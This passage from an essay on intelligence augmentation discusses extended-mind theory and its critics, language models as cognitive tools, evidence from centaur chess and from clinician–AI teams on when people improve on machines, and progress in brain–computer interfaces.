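Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it only gives him the memory that Inga already had. The parity principle therefore gives no reason to expect a superhuman mind, which would require a tool to do something that brains can't. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a second wave of extended-mind theorists who dropped the requirement that a tool must work like part of a brain. They think a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, and *From Computers to Cultivation* gives the example of multiplying very large numbers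 with pencil and paper. This version of the theory suits Vinge's hopes much better, but it gives up the argument from similarity that made Otto's case persuasive.

### Connected to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accepted that thinking could in principle extend beyond the body but denied that anyone had found a real case. Their best-known objection is that an object isn't part of a mind just because it is connected to one. A plant would die without sunlight, but the sun isn't part of the plant. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they called this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy and mocked it with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

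Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that he had never claimed a pencil could think. No single brain cell can think either, and a cell is part of a mind because of the job it does in a larger system. On his view, the connection matters because it lets the pencil or notebook do such a job. This is a good reply to the riddle, but it doesn't settle how much of a job an object has to do. Adams and Aizawa wanted an account of what makes any process cognitive before they would count notebooks as part of a mind.

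Adams and Aizawa proposed that thoughts have meaning without anyone assigning it to them, while ink marks in a notebook mean "53rd Street" only because English speakers have agreed on how to read them. Clark replied that people also think with conventional symbols inside their heads. Someone who multiplies by picturing digits on a page is using symbols whose meaning comes from the same kind of agreement, and nobody doubts that this is thinking. The reply weakens the objection, though Adams and Aizawa could say that the brain still has to contribute some meaning of its own and the notebook never does.

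The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that Otto's notebook doesn't behave much like human memory. When people have learned to pair one word with another, the old pairing interferes with learning a new one. They also remember words better if they came up with the words themselves. The notebook has neither quirk, so grouping notebooks with brains would make it harder for scientists studying memory to generalize about either. Clark's side can answer that a Martian whose memory lacked these quirks would still have beliefs, so the quirks can't be essential to having them.

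Rupert thought a more modest view, embedded cognition, explained the same facts. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, proponents of both views accept that people depend heavily on their surroundings, but only extended-mind theorists count parts of those surroundings as literal parts of the mind. Rupert later added that a mind is a lasting set of abilities that a person brings to many tasks. By that standard, a pencil picked up for one sum is a tool, and even a phone would be part of the mind only if it were involved in nearly everything its owner did.

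*Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) rejects the extended mind more bluntly, comparing it to the idea that the US government could have a headache. On this view, mental states are states that someone feels, and no one feels what is stored in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers had already conceded that experiences may depend only on the brain, so the comparison doesn't count against their claim about Otto's beliefs. The paper also argues that people can define "cognition" as widely or narrowly as they like, which is harder to answer. Clark and Chalmers said they were recommending a wider use of the word "belief" because they thought it explained more.

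No experiment has ended the dispute. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) still treats the boundary between being coupled to a mind and being part of one as contested. It also argues that anyone who disrupts a system that people reason with owes them a justification, even if the system is only a support. Clark and Chalmers had suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. One can object to taking away Otto's notebook without deciding whether it is part of his mind, because losing it would do him great harm either way.

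### Remembering what a computer has saved

A tool that takes over part of someone's memory might change how the rest of it works while the tool is available. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), Risko and Gilbert's 2016 review of cognitive offloading found evidence that offloading helps people with the task in front of them but leaves them worse at remembering or doing the same thing unaided. People also often decide what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. For example, someone who underrates their memory will write down things they would have remembered anyway.

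The psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the most famous experiments in *Science* in 2011. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase it recalled more afterwards than those who believed the computer would save it. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. In a third, participants were slower to name the colours of words connected with the internet after trying to answer hard questions, which suggested that such questions make people think of computers.

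These results have a poor replication record. In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, did not find the effect in the experiment with coloured words. Margondai and colleagues report that parts of the 2011 work have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they cite it only as history. The experiment on saving and erasing has replicated somewhat better. In 2021 the psychologists Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well, provided they had reason to think the saving was reliable. This fits Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on reliability, but it doesn't favour their view over Rupert's. A sensible person makes less effort to remember what a dependable colleague has written down, whether or not the colleague's notes are part of that person's mind.

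Saving information can also help. Storm and Sean Stone reported in 2015 that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second. The benefit seems to come from having less to hold in mind, as with paper in long multiplication.

Clark and Chalmers had asked whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else put in his notebook. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo that comes close to testing this. Volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and the researchers secretly added one. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been on the list all along. The trick worked because they accepted their notes automatically, as Otto does.

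### Language models and the problem of trust

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now use a language model in roughly this way. The table compares a language model with Otto's notebook.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A language model that someone uses all day |
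|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without it | Heavy users come close |
| Easy access | He always carries it | Good, as long as the service works |
| Automatic trust | He never checks it | Risky, because some answers are wrong |
| Accepted in the past | He wrote every entry | Usually not, because the answer is new |

Otto's notebook contains the museum's address before he opens it. A language model composes its answer when asked and may answer differently the next time, so there is often no stored entry that the user could already have believed. The model is therefore more like the rotate button in Tetris than like the notebook, and it is easier to argue that it takes part in someone's thinking than that it contains their beliefs.

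Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think neither category quite fits. They coined "midtended" for work that lies between what a person intentionally creates and what an outside process contributes. When a program finishes a writer's sentence and the writer keeps the ending, it can be hard to say whose idea the ending was.

Automatic trust is a bigger problem, because it is both a condition of extension and a common cause of error. Suppose that someone accepts 20 answers in a row without checking, and that each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is

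$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

With a notebook whose entries are right 99.9% of the time, it would be about 98%. These figures are made up, but they show why a level of trust that is harmless for Otto could mislead someone who relies on a model for a long piece of reasoning. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model fails the original conditions and is "consulted, not extended". On their account, a model becomes part of a user's mind only when the user is careless, and its mistakes come with it. Tests of human–computer teams give a better idea of how often such trust does harm.

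According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that AI systems can in principle become parts of extended minds, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", or care about which thinking people let AI do for them. This suggests that users might get round the problem by learning which tasks a model does well and trusting it automatically on those. People already trust calculators this way, without checking every result, because they or someone else established long ago that calculators are reliable. But a model may answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong, so past success is a weaker guide than it is with a calculator. This difficulty should shrink as models become more reliable.

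In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) offered a more practical category, the AI extender, which is an AI system that someone uses as a tightly connected part of their own thinking rather than one that works independently. They placed extenders on a continuum from external systems only loosely connected to the person to processes that the person has learned to do without the tool. Someone who learns to multiply on paper and later does it by imagining the page has moved towards the second end. Margondai and colleagues prefer this idea to the original conditions because it doesn't require automatic trust. It also draws attention to the loss of skill that comes from relying on a tool, and to risks that notebooks hardly pose, such as a tool manipulating its user.

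### Who is at the centre

A language model can also be given a notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark built a system called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy, and described it in *ChatGPT, extended* (2025). They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a GPT model along with the question. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model described Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment if it had the passages, and otherwise mentioned the name's Germanic origins.

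Smart and colleagues then asked whether the model had an extended mind, or at least an extended memory. One difficulty was that its training data had evidently included some of Clark's work, since it also identified Otto correctly when told only to impersonate Clark. They didn't think this mattered much, since someone who could work out 777 × 999 mentally but uses paper is still using the paper. A more serious problem was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model never decided to look anything up. The surrounding program searched and gave it the results. Smart therefore concluded that Digital Andy did not qualify, although his co-authors did not all agree about how much this mattered.

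Newer models can decide when to search or use a tool, which removes that objection. *The Library Theorem* (2026) accordingly treats a model with an indexed file store as a single extended system, as long as the model consults the files. So if the extended mind is a good argument that a person and a computer form one greater mind, it is an equally good argument that an AI and its tools form one without a person.

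It is also unclear which of them would be at the centre when a person and an AI work together. Clark held that human thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends into tools, because the brain is the core and "currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him and challenges this assumption, proposing that a machine could be at the centre, with people among the resources it draws on. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI agent for a proof, answers two questions from it along the way, and receives the proof a day later. The agent chose the steps and decided when to consult the mathematician, much as Otto decides when to open his notebook. If the two form one superhuman mind, it is hard to see why that mind should count as the mathematician's.

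Nyholm (2023) considers another description, in which AI lets people behave in artificially intelligent ways without extending their minds. This fits the mathematician who can't follow the proof, but it fits less well if the mathematician understands each step, spots a gap and suggests how to close it, because the result then depends on both the mathematician and the AI. Engelbart would have counted only the second case as augmentation, and he wouldn't have needed to decide where the mind ends to make that distinction.

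## Human–computer teams put to the test, 1998–2026

Experiments can show whether a person improves on what a machine does alone, even if philosophers never agree on where a mind ends. Chess was a natural place to start because every game has a clear result. By 1993 chess programs could beat almost everyone. Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and programs, hoping this would help IA research as much as admitting computers had helped AI.

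### León, 1998

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format they called advanced chess. Each player could consult a PC beside the board, which had a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games.

Kasparov and Topalov won two games each and drew the other two, and Kasparov then won a play-off at five-minute chess, The Independent reported. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the programs caught tactical blunders for both players, which removed his advantage in calculating. He thought the games were far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult the machine.

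Ten games are too few to prove much, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues report that AI tools raised the output of novice customer-support agents by about 30% or more, and that the weakest writers improved most. A tool that helps weaker players most is very useful, but it does little to make the best player better than anyone has ever been. We also can't tell from the León match whether either man improved on his program, because no program played alone.

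### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and programs could enter. Players came to call a human–computer team a centaur. Several grandmasters entered with computers. Hydra, a machine built for chess, also entered but was eliminated early. The winners called themselves ZackS, and many spectators suspected that a famous grandmaster was helping them.

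They were Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and says that some of their opponents were 1,000 points stronger. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score per game against someone *D* points stronger is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

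A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score roughly one point in every 317 games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Cramton and Stephen beat a grandmaster and his strong helper 2.5–1.5 in the final.

They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, which they owned or borrowed, and mostly ran the programs Shredder and Fritz. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the programs agreed on. Each man then explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. In the game that decided the final, nearly every program recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved their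 queen instead, because they saw this would drive the opposing queen to a worse square before Black could advance his central pawns.

Kasparov concluded that process mattered more than talent or hardware. He said that weak players using computers with a good process beat both a strong computer alone and strong players using computers with a worse process. This was close to what Engelbart had said about methods and training, and it became the best-known lesson of freestyle chess.

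The evidence for this claim is thinner than its fame suggests. ZackS took the title by winning one game of the final and drawing three. They won that game with an opening idea that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game, after playing hundreds of test games with the opening. They were "weak" at chess without computers, but they were probably among the strongest people in the tournament at preparing openings and running programs. Their process didn't keep them ahead either. In June 2007 a ZackS entry scored four points out of eight in another freestyle event and came 54th of 112, according to the table in Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Other teams may have learned the same methods by then.

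### The shrinking human contribution

The machines also did better. The program Rybka won that 2007 qualifying event, running on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves. About half the entrants, including five of the ten who qualified for the final, let their programs play unattended. No grandmaster qualified. A few months earlier, the winning entry's operator had come second last in a final because of software bugs and lost connections, so people still contributed partly by keeping the machine running properly.

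*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a chess program released in 2013, to compare the quality of play in 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 with that in about as many by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred moves, 85 came from freestyle. However, the freestyle entrants' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Average error is probably the better measure, since a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and be just as good. But the computers that did best had much more time per game than the freestyle players, and many freestyle entrants were programs playing alone. The comparison suggests that by 2008 any advantage from involving a person was already small.

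In 2014 thirty invited players met in a 29-round tournament. Nickel (2014) counted the games between centaurs and unattended programs in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. After 18 rounds the centaurs had won 24 of these games, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. They had played White more often, which is an advantage. They scored about 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%. That equals a lead of roughly 30 rating points, which could easily be luck in 96 games. A centaur team won the tournament (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014), but most of the entrants were centaurs.

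Nickel, who directed the event, thought people still helped by choosing long-term plans, deciding which positions needed more analysis, and comparing programs that disagreed. They also lost time operating the machines and sometimes entered the wrong move. An unattended program could calculate without interruption, even while its opponent thought. A private program running on powerful hardware scored exactly even against centaurs over 30 games. Some of those centaurs had weaker computers, so their human players may still have been adding something.

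One game shows how hard it had become for a player to improve on his programs. Playing Black, he could have won by giving check with his queen, but his programs rated the move as no better than a draw, so he traded queens and lost the winning chance. He had spent about three and a half minutes on the move. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Stockfish took about three minutes to find the check, but Houdini, another leading program, took 80 minutes just to rank it first. By then, people could improve on the programs mostly by recognizing when not to trust them. In this game, a person could have helped by noticing that the position deserved a longer look, or by asking a different program.

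Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the rules allow them to use programs. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how the game changed. In the fifth world championship, long before strong programs, Hans Berliner finished with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards, who wrote the paper, won the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Players drew 119 of the 136 games (87.5%) in that final, according to an article reposted on Slashdot.

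Edwards had outthought the programs in earlier games. In one, a published book and the programs of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Black could block the position and draw. Edwards saw that a different rook move led to an ending he could win, too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. By the time of the world final, new engines built on neural networks had overcome most such weaknesses. Against the Russian player Sergey Osipov, Edwards tried to win by slowly rearranging his pieces behind fixed pawns. He spent dozens of moves getting Osipov to advance one black pawn, then found that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed plans, but the game still ended in a draw.

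In August 2026 the official in charge of the championships reported that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws (Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The unfinished games may include some wins, since players often agree to a quick draw when neither side has anything to play for. But draws also limit what we can now learn from chess. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a partner can add almost nothing to a player who is close to perfect, a limit that doesn't apply to a scientist looking for a cure.

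By 2024 the leading chess engines differed enough that it was again useful to choose which one to trust in a given position, but a program rather than a person made that choice, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

According to the summary in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen concluded from this history that no useful combination of a person and a machine will last more than ten years, because the person will soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that chess tells us little about other work because it has a limited set of moves and hides nothing from the players. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been the ones urging people to generalise from chess. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't justify his own generalisation. The ten-year figure also depends on the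 starting date. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and people may still have been helping slightly 17 years later, in 2014.

For a few years, the strongest chess players in the world were probably teams of people and computers. Together they could do something that neither the best people nor the best machines could do alone, though only in a board game. This fits Vinge's later description of amplified people as first movers.

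### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

The decline follows from simple arithmetic when a machine answers a question and a person has the final say. The person can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. So the number of cases the team gets right is

$$\text{team} = \text{machine} + \text{errors corrected} - \text{right answers spoiled}$$

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right. A person reviewing its answers corrects 5 of the 10 errors but changes 7 right answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 90 + 5 − 7 = 88. The team does worse than the machine alone, even though the person caught half of its errors.

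Now suppose the machine gets 99 right, leaving one error to catch. If a person corrects that error but spoils one right answer, the team still has 99 right, and if they spoil two, it has 98.

What matters is how often the person intervenes correctly compared with how often they intervene wrongly. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *q* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is

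$$p + (1-p)q - pr$$

which beats the machine's only if

$$\frac{q}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a machine is right 90% of the time, a person must be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for the team to match the machine's accuracy. When the machine is right 99% of the time, the person must be 99 times as likely. The table shows what happens as the machine improves while the same person continues to correct half of all errors and spoil 7 in every 90 right answers.

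| Machine right, of 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team right | Effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 4.7 | 75.3 | +15.3 |
| 80 | 10 | 6.2 | 83.8 | +3.8 |
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 88 | −2 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 91.8 | −7.2 |

This person stops helping when the machine reaches about 87. The team's score keeps rising after that, so anyone who measures only the team may credit the partnership with the progress. To find out what the person contributes, a researcher also has to test the machine alone.

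Real people correct and spoil answers at varying rates. As the machine improves, they might learn to leave it alone and spoil fewer answers, or they might correct fewer because the remaining errors are the hardest to notice. Only experiments can show whether people know when to defer to the machine.

### Deciding and creating

The largest collection of such experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. As Margondai and colleagues report the results, teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23.

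The result depended heavily on which partner was better. Adding the AI to a better-performing person produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone, while adding a person to a better-performing AI produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The table above shows the same pattern, which counts against the hope that a person can keep improving on a machine that has overtaken them.

These results are dated, because the experiments mostly used simple programs that sorted cases into categories, before today's language models existed. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. "Whichever partner was better" is a demanding standard, because people often don't know in advance which partner that will be. A hospital that can't tell whether its doctors or its software are more accurate might sensibly use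 both.

Results also depended on the task. Teaming up lowered performance on decisions, but teams did better when they had to create something. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) treats this contrast as central to the field. The evidence for gains in creative work is much weaker, because only about a tenth of Vaccaro's comparisons involved it. Such gains are plausible, though, because a writer can keep the machine's best paragraph, discard its worst and add something it left out, while a doctor who disagrees with the machine's diagnosis has to choose between the two.

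### Doctors, patients and language models

Some of the clearest tests of people working with language models come from medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave physicians difficult cases to diagnose, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so using it could have raised the physicians' scores by 18 points, but they gained almost nothing.

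Members of the public did no better. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or failed to take up a correct suggestion. The 95% partly reflects the full case descriptions the researchers gave the models, which real patients would have to supply themselves.

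Too much trust in the machine wasn't the main problem for either of these groups. Radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and on average its help didn't improve their accuracy. But people can also trust an AI too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists false suggestions that they said came from an AI, and the radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists resisted better but were still misled. Trusting a language model the way Otto trusts his notebook carries the same risk.

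A better machine can also make its user less careful. In an experiment, Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a more accurate AI examined job applications less closely, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately less accurate one. In terms of the arithmetic, they corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors. If that is common, the person stops helping even sooner than the table suggests.

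People also find it hard to tell which tasks a machine can do. In a 2023 experiment, management consultants who used AI finished about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster when the work was within the model's abilities. On a similar-looking task just beyond those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without AI. This shows that people did not know when to stop relying on the AI, though the experiment didn't compare the teams with the AI alone.

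Teams do sometimes outperform both of their members. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people working with an unreliable language model did better than either the people or the model alone. The people could question the model and check its answers, and each side had information the other lacked. These conditions favor teamwork, but they become rarer as the model's knowledge grows to include nearly all of the person's.

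### Better partnerships

People who believe in augmentation can reasonably reply that many of these experiments tested people an hour after giving them an unfamiliar program. Engelbart, who wanted users to train for months, would have expected little from so short a trial. Cramton and Stephen, by contrast, had spent years learning how their chess programs went wrong.

According to Tong's review, a good partnership would need the person and the machine to share an understanding of the task, how the machine works, what each is good at, and who does what. On this account, the machine's explanations build that understanding, and both sides adapt as they work together. For example, a user who is warned that a program often mistakes noise for a signal knows when to overrule it. The user should then correct a larger share of the program's errors without spoiling a larger share of its right answers.

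Tong also describes a disagreement about what the machine should be. Licklider wanted something like a colleague, while the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for a "supertool" that automates a great deal but leaves the person in control. A digital camera, for example, adjusts the exposure and steadies the image, but the photographer still decides what picture to take. Shneiderman thinks calling machines teammates makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

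A better design does help. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a system in which the clinician and the AI each gave a separate opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, against 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. This is a much larger gain than Goh's doctors got. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the teams was small enough to be due to chance. The design gave clinicians most of the benefit of the AI, but there was no sign that they improved on its diagnoses.

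Design can also have drawbacks. Margondai and colleagues report that features explaining an AI's workings helped people judge how far to trust it, but made some of them feel less in control of their decisions. To check whether a reviewer is helping, they suggest slipping known errors into the AI's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. An employer would also have to count the right answers the reviewer changed, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error.

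The defenders also argue that tests with an answer key leave out much of what people contribute. The rules of chess define winning, but no rule settles whether a patient should choose a treatment that offers more years or one that offers more comfort. A doctor or machine that chose for the patient could be wrong in a way no diagnosis test would detect. Margondai and colleagues separate two abilities that people often call judgment, knowing what to want and being able to check the result. The ability to check may fade without practice, but they see less reason to expect that knowing what to want will fade.

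This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't support the idea that the machine makes them superhuman. People don't need exceptional intelligence to know which treatment they prefer. The patient has the final say because it is the patient's life, and that would be true even if the machine supplied every fact, forecast and diagnosis. An AI might even help the patient work out what they want, by describing what each choice would be like or pointing out that two of their wishes conflict.

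Defenders could reasonably answer that the most valuable work lies between these cases. A scientist deciding which question to study both judges what matters and predicts what will succeed. Researchers can in principle compare how accurately scientists, machines and teams make these predictions. But the results may take years to arrive, and by then the machine in the experiment will be long out of date.

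## Direct links between brains and computers, 1998–2026

The chess players and doctors in these experiments read a screen and answered with their hands or voices, steps that a brain–computer interface skips. In 1993, Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. He also thought surgeons might not have to choose the exact neurons, because people could learn to use whichever ones the device reached.

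Vinge thought a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system, then place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. He thought adding a new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and he was sure that just putting a grid of receivers into a fully developed brain wouldn't work. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the grid already in place. He expected no gains for IA in the first years, but thought the experiments might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

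Engineers have made most progress on the link for patients, though the people using it still communicate at well below 100 bits a second.

### From electrodes to letters

Most implants for communication read the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, which stays active when a paralysed person tries to move. Electrodes pick up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons, and a computer measures the activity at each electrode many times a second. To calibrate the system, the user attempts a series of known movements while a program called a decoder learns which pattern of activity goes with which movement. The decoder then estimates from each new pattern what the user is trying to do, and the computer turns the estimate into a cursor movement, a letter or a sound.

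In March 2026 BrainGate, an American research group, reported a brain-computer interface for typing. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two participants with paralysis attempted 30 different finger movements, each standing for a key on a virtual keyboard. A language model then corrected the resulting letters. The participants needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). One of them reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

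Characters per minute is an incomplete measure, because choosing among 26 letters conveys more than choosing between yes and no, and because errors destroy information. Researchers often use a formula that allows for both. If a user picks from *N* equally likely options and the system gets the choice right with probability *P*, each selection conveys

$$\log_2 N + P \log_2 P + (1-P) \log_2 \frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

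bits. The first term is what a perfect selection would convey. The other two are negative and subtract what the errors cost, on the assumption that a wrong choice is equally likely to be any of the other options. For 26 letters at 90% accuracy, the formula gives

$$4.70 - 0.14 - 0.80 \approx 3.8\ \text{bits}$$

so someone who picks 90 letters a minute, or 1.5 a second, conveys about 5.7 bits a second.

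A 2021 implant decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that at only 1.5 bits a second, counting English text at about one bit per character because a reader can often guess the next letter. Treating every character as equally likely would give a higher figure, which would suit a random password, where guessing doesn't help. Bit rates for two implants are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

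Delay also matters. A decoder that waits longer has more signal to work with, but a long delay makes conversation impractical. The implant maker Paradromics reports that its device passed 200 bits a second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. These figures come from tests of the equipment, in which nobody was using it to communicate.

### Giving back speech and movement

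In 1998 the neurologist Philip Kennedy and the neurosurgeon Roy Bakay implanted electrodes in Johnny Ray, who could no longer move or speak after a stroke. Ray learned to move a cursor and pick out letters, though very slowly. In 2004 Matthew Nagle, who had been paralysed in a stabbing, received a BrainGate implant with 96 electrodes and used it to open e-mail and control a television.

Later systems decoded speech, which people produce much faster than they can point at letters. A 2023 implant decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but it got about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. The next year a team at the University of California, Davis, reported accuracy of up to 97.5% for Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Regular use is better evidence of usefulness than a laboratory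 record, and *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell has since used the implant independently every day for two years. His use totals some 3,800 hours, or about five hours a day, and he works full time with no researchers present.

The Davis system turned Harrell's attempted speech into text, then read it aloud. In 2025 the team reported a version that produced sound directly, with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. Harrell could use it to interrupt, stress a word and sing simple tunes, but listeners understood only about 60% of the words. Because this version didn't wait for the rest of the sentence, it couldn't use later words to correct a doubtful one.

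Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, implanted its first device in a person, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Many of the device's electrode threads later slipped out of place. With only 15% of the electrodes working, Arbaugh still set a personal record that summer of 9.51 bits a second at clicking on a highlighted square in a grid, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. On a grid of 900 squares, one correct click a second comes to log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits a second.

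Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants have exceeded 10, including one, Nick, who did so in his first week. Others have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and Neuralink wants to reach 140 in a trial aimed at restoring speech.

The table puts the typing and speech results on the same scale by assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, and ignoring errors.

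| Person or system | Speed per minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters | 1.5 |
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 110 characters | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 | 40 words | 3.3 |
| Average person at a keyboard | 51 words | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 words | 5.2 |
| Very fast typist | 120 words | 10 |
| Neuralink's aim for speech | 140 words | 11.7 |
| Person narrating a talk | 160 words | 13.3 |

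The average typing speed on a keyboard comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times (2024). Any of these speeds would be an enormous gain for Harrell, who could hardly make himself understood. A healthy person would type more slowly with either of the 2026 implants than with a keyboard, and would still talk faster than the speed Neuralink is aiming for in its speech trial. The cursor results come closest to exceeding healthy ability, and they are compared with an average person using a mouse. Slightly beating that average is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands, but it doesn't improve anyone's thinking.

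The rapid progress also gives little evidence of how far the technology can go beyond healthy performance. A paralysed person's motor cortex already produces the signals that a healthy body would turn into speech and movement, so the engineers' job is to read them. To far outperform a healthy person, someone with an implant would need it to read something in the brain that the hands and voice are too slow to express.

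### Whether fingers are the bottleneck

Elon Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", and that fingers are "just too slow" for communicating with a computer. He also sees merging with AI as a way to stay safe from it. Engelbart made a similar complaint about limited motor channels in 1962, though he wanted better tools for the hands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report.

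The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued against this route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He began with the risks of surgery, which include infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. In one study, patients with deep brain implants for Parkinson's disease did worse than others at verbal fluency and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body.

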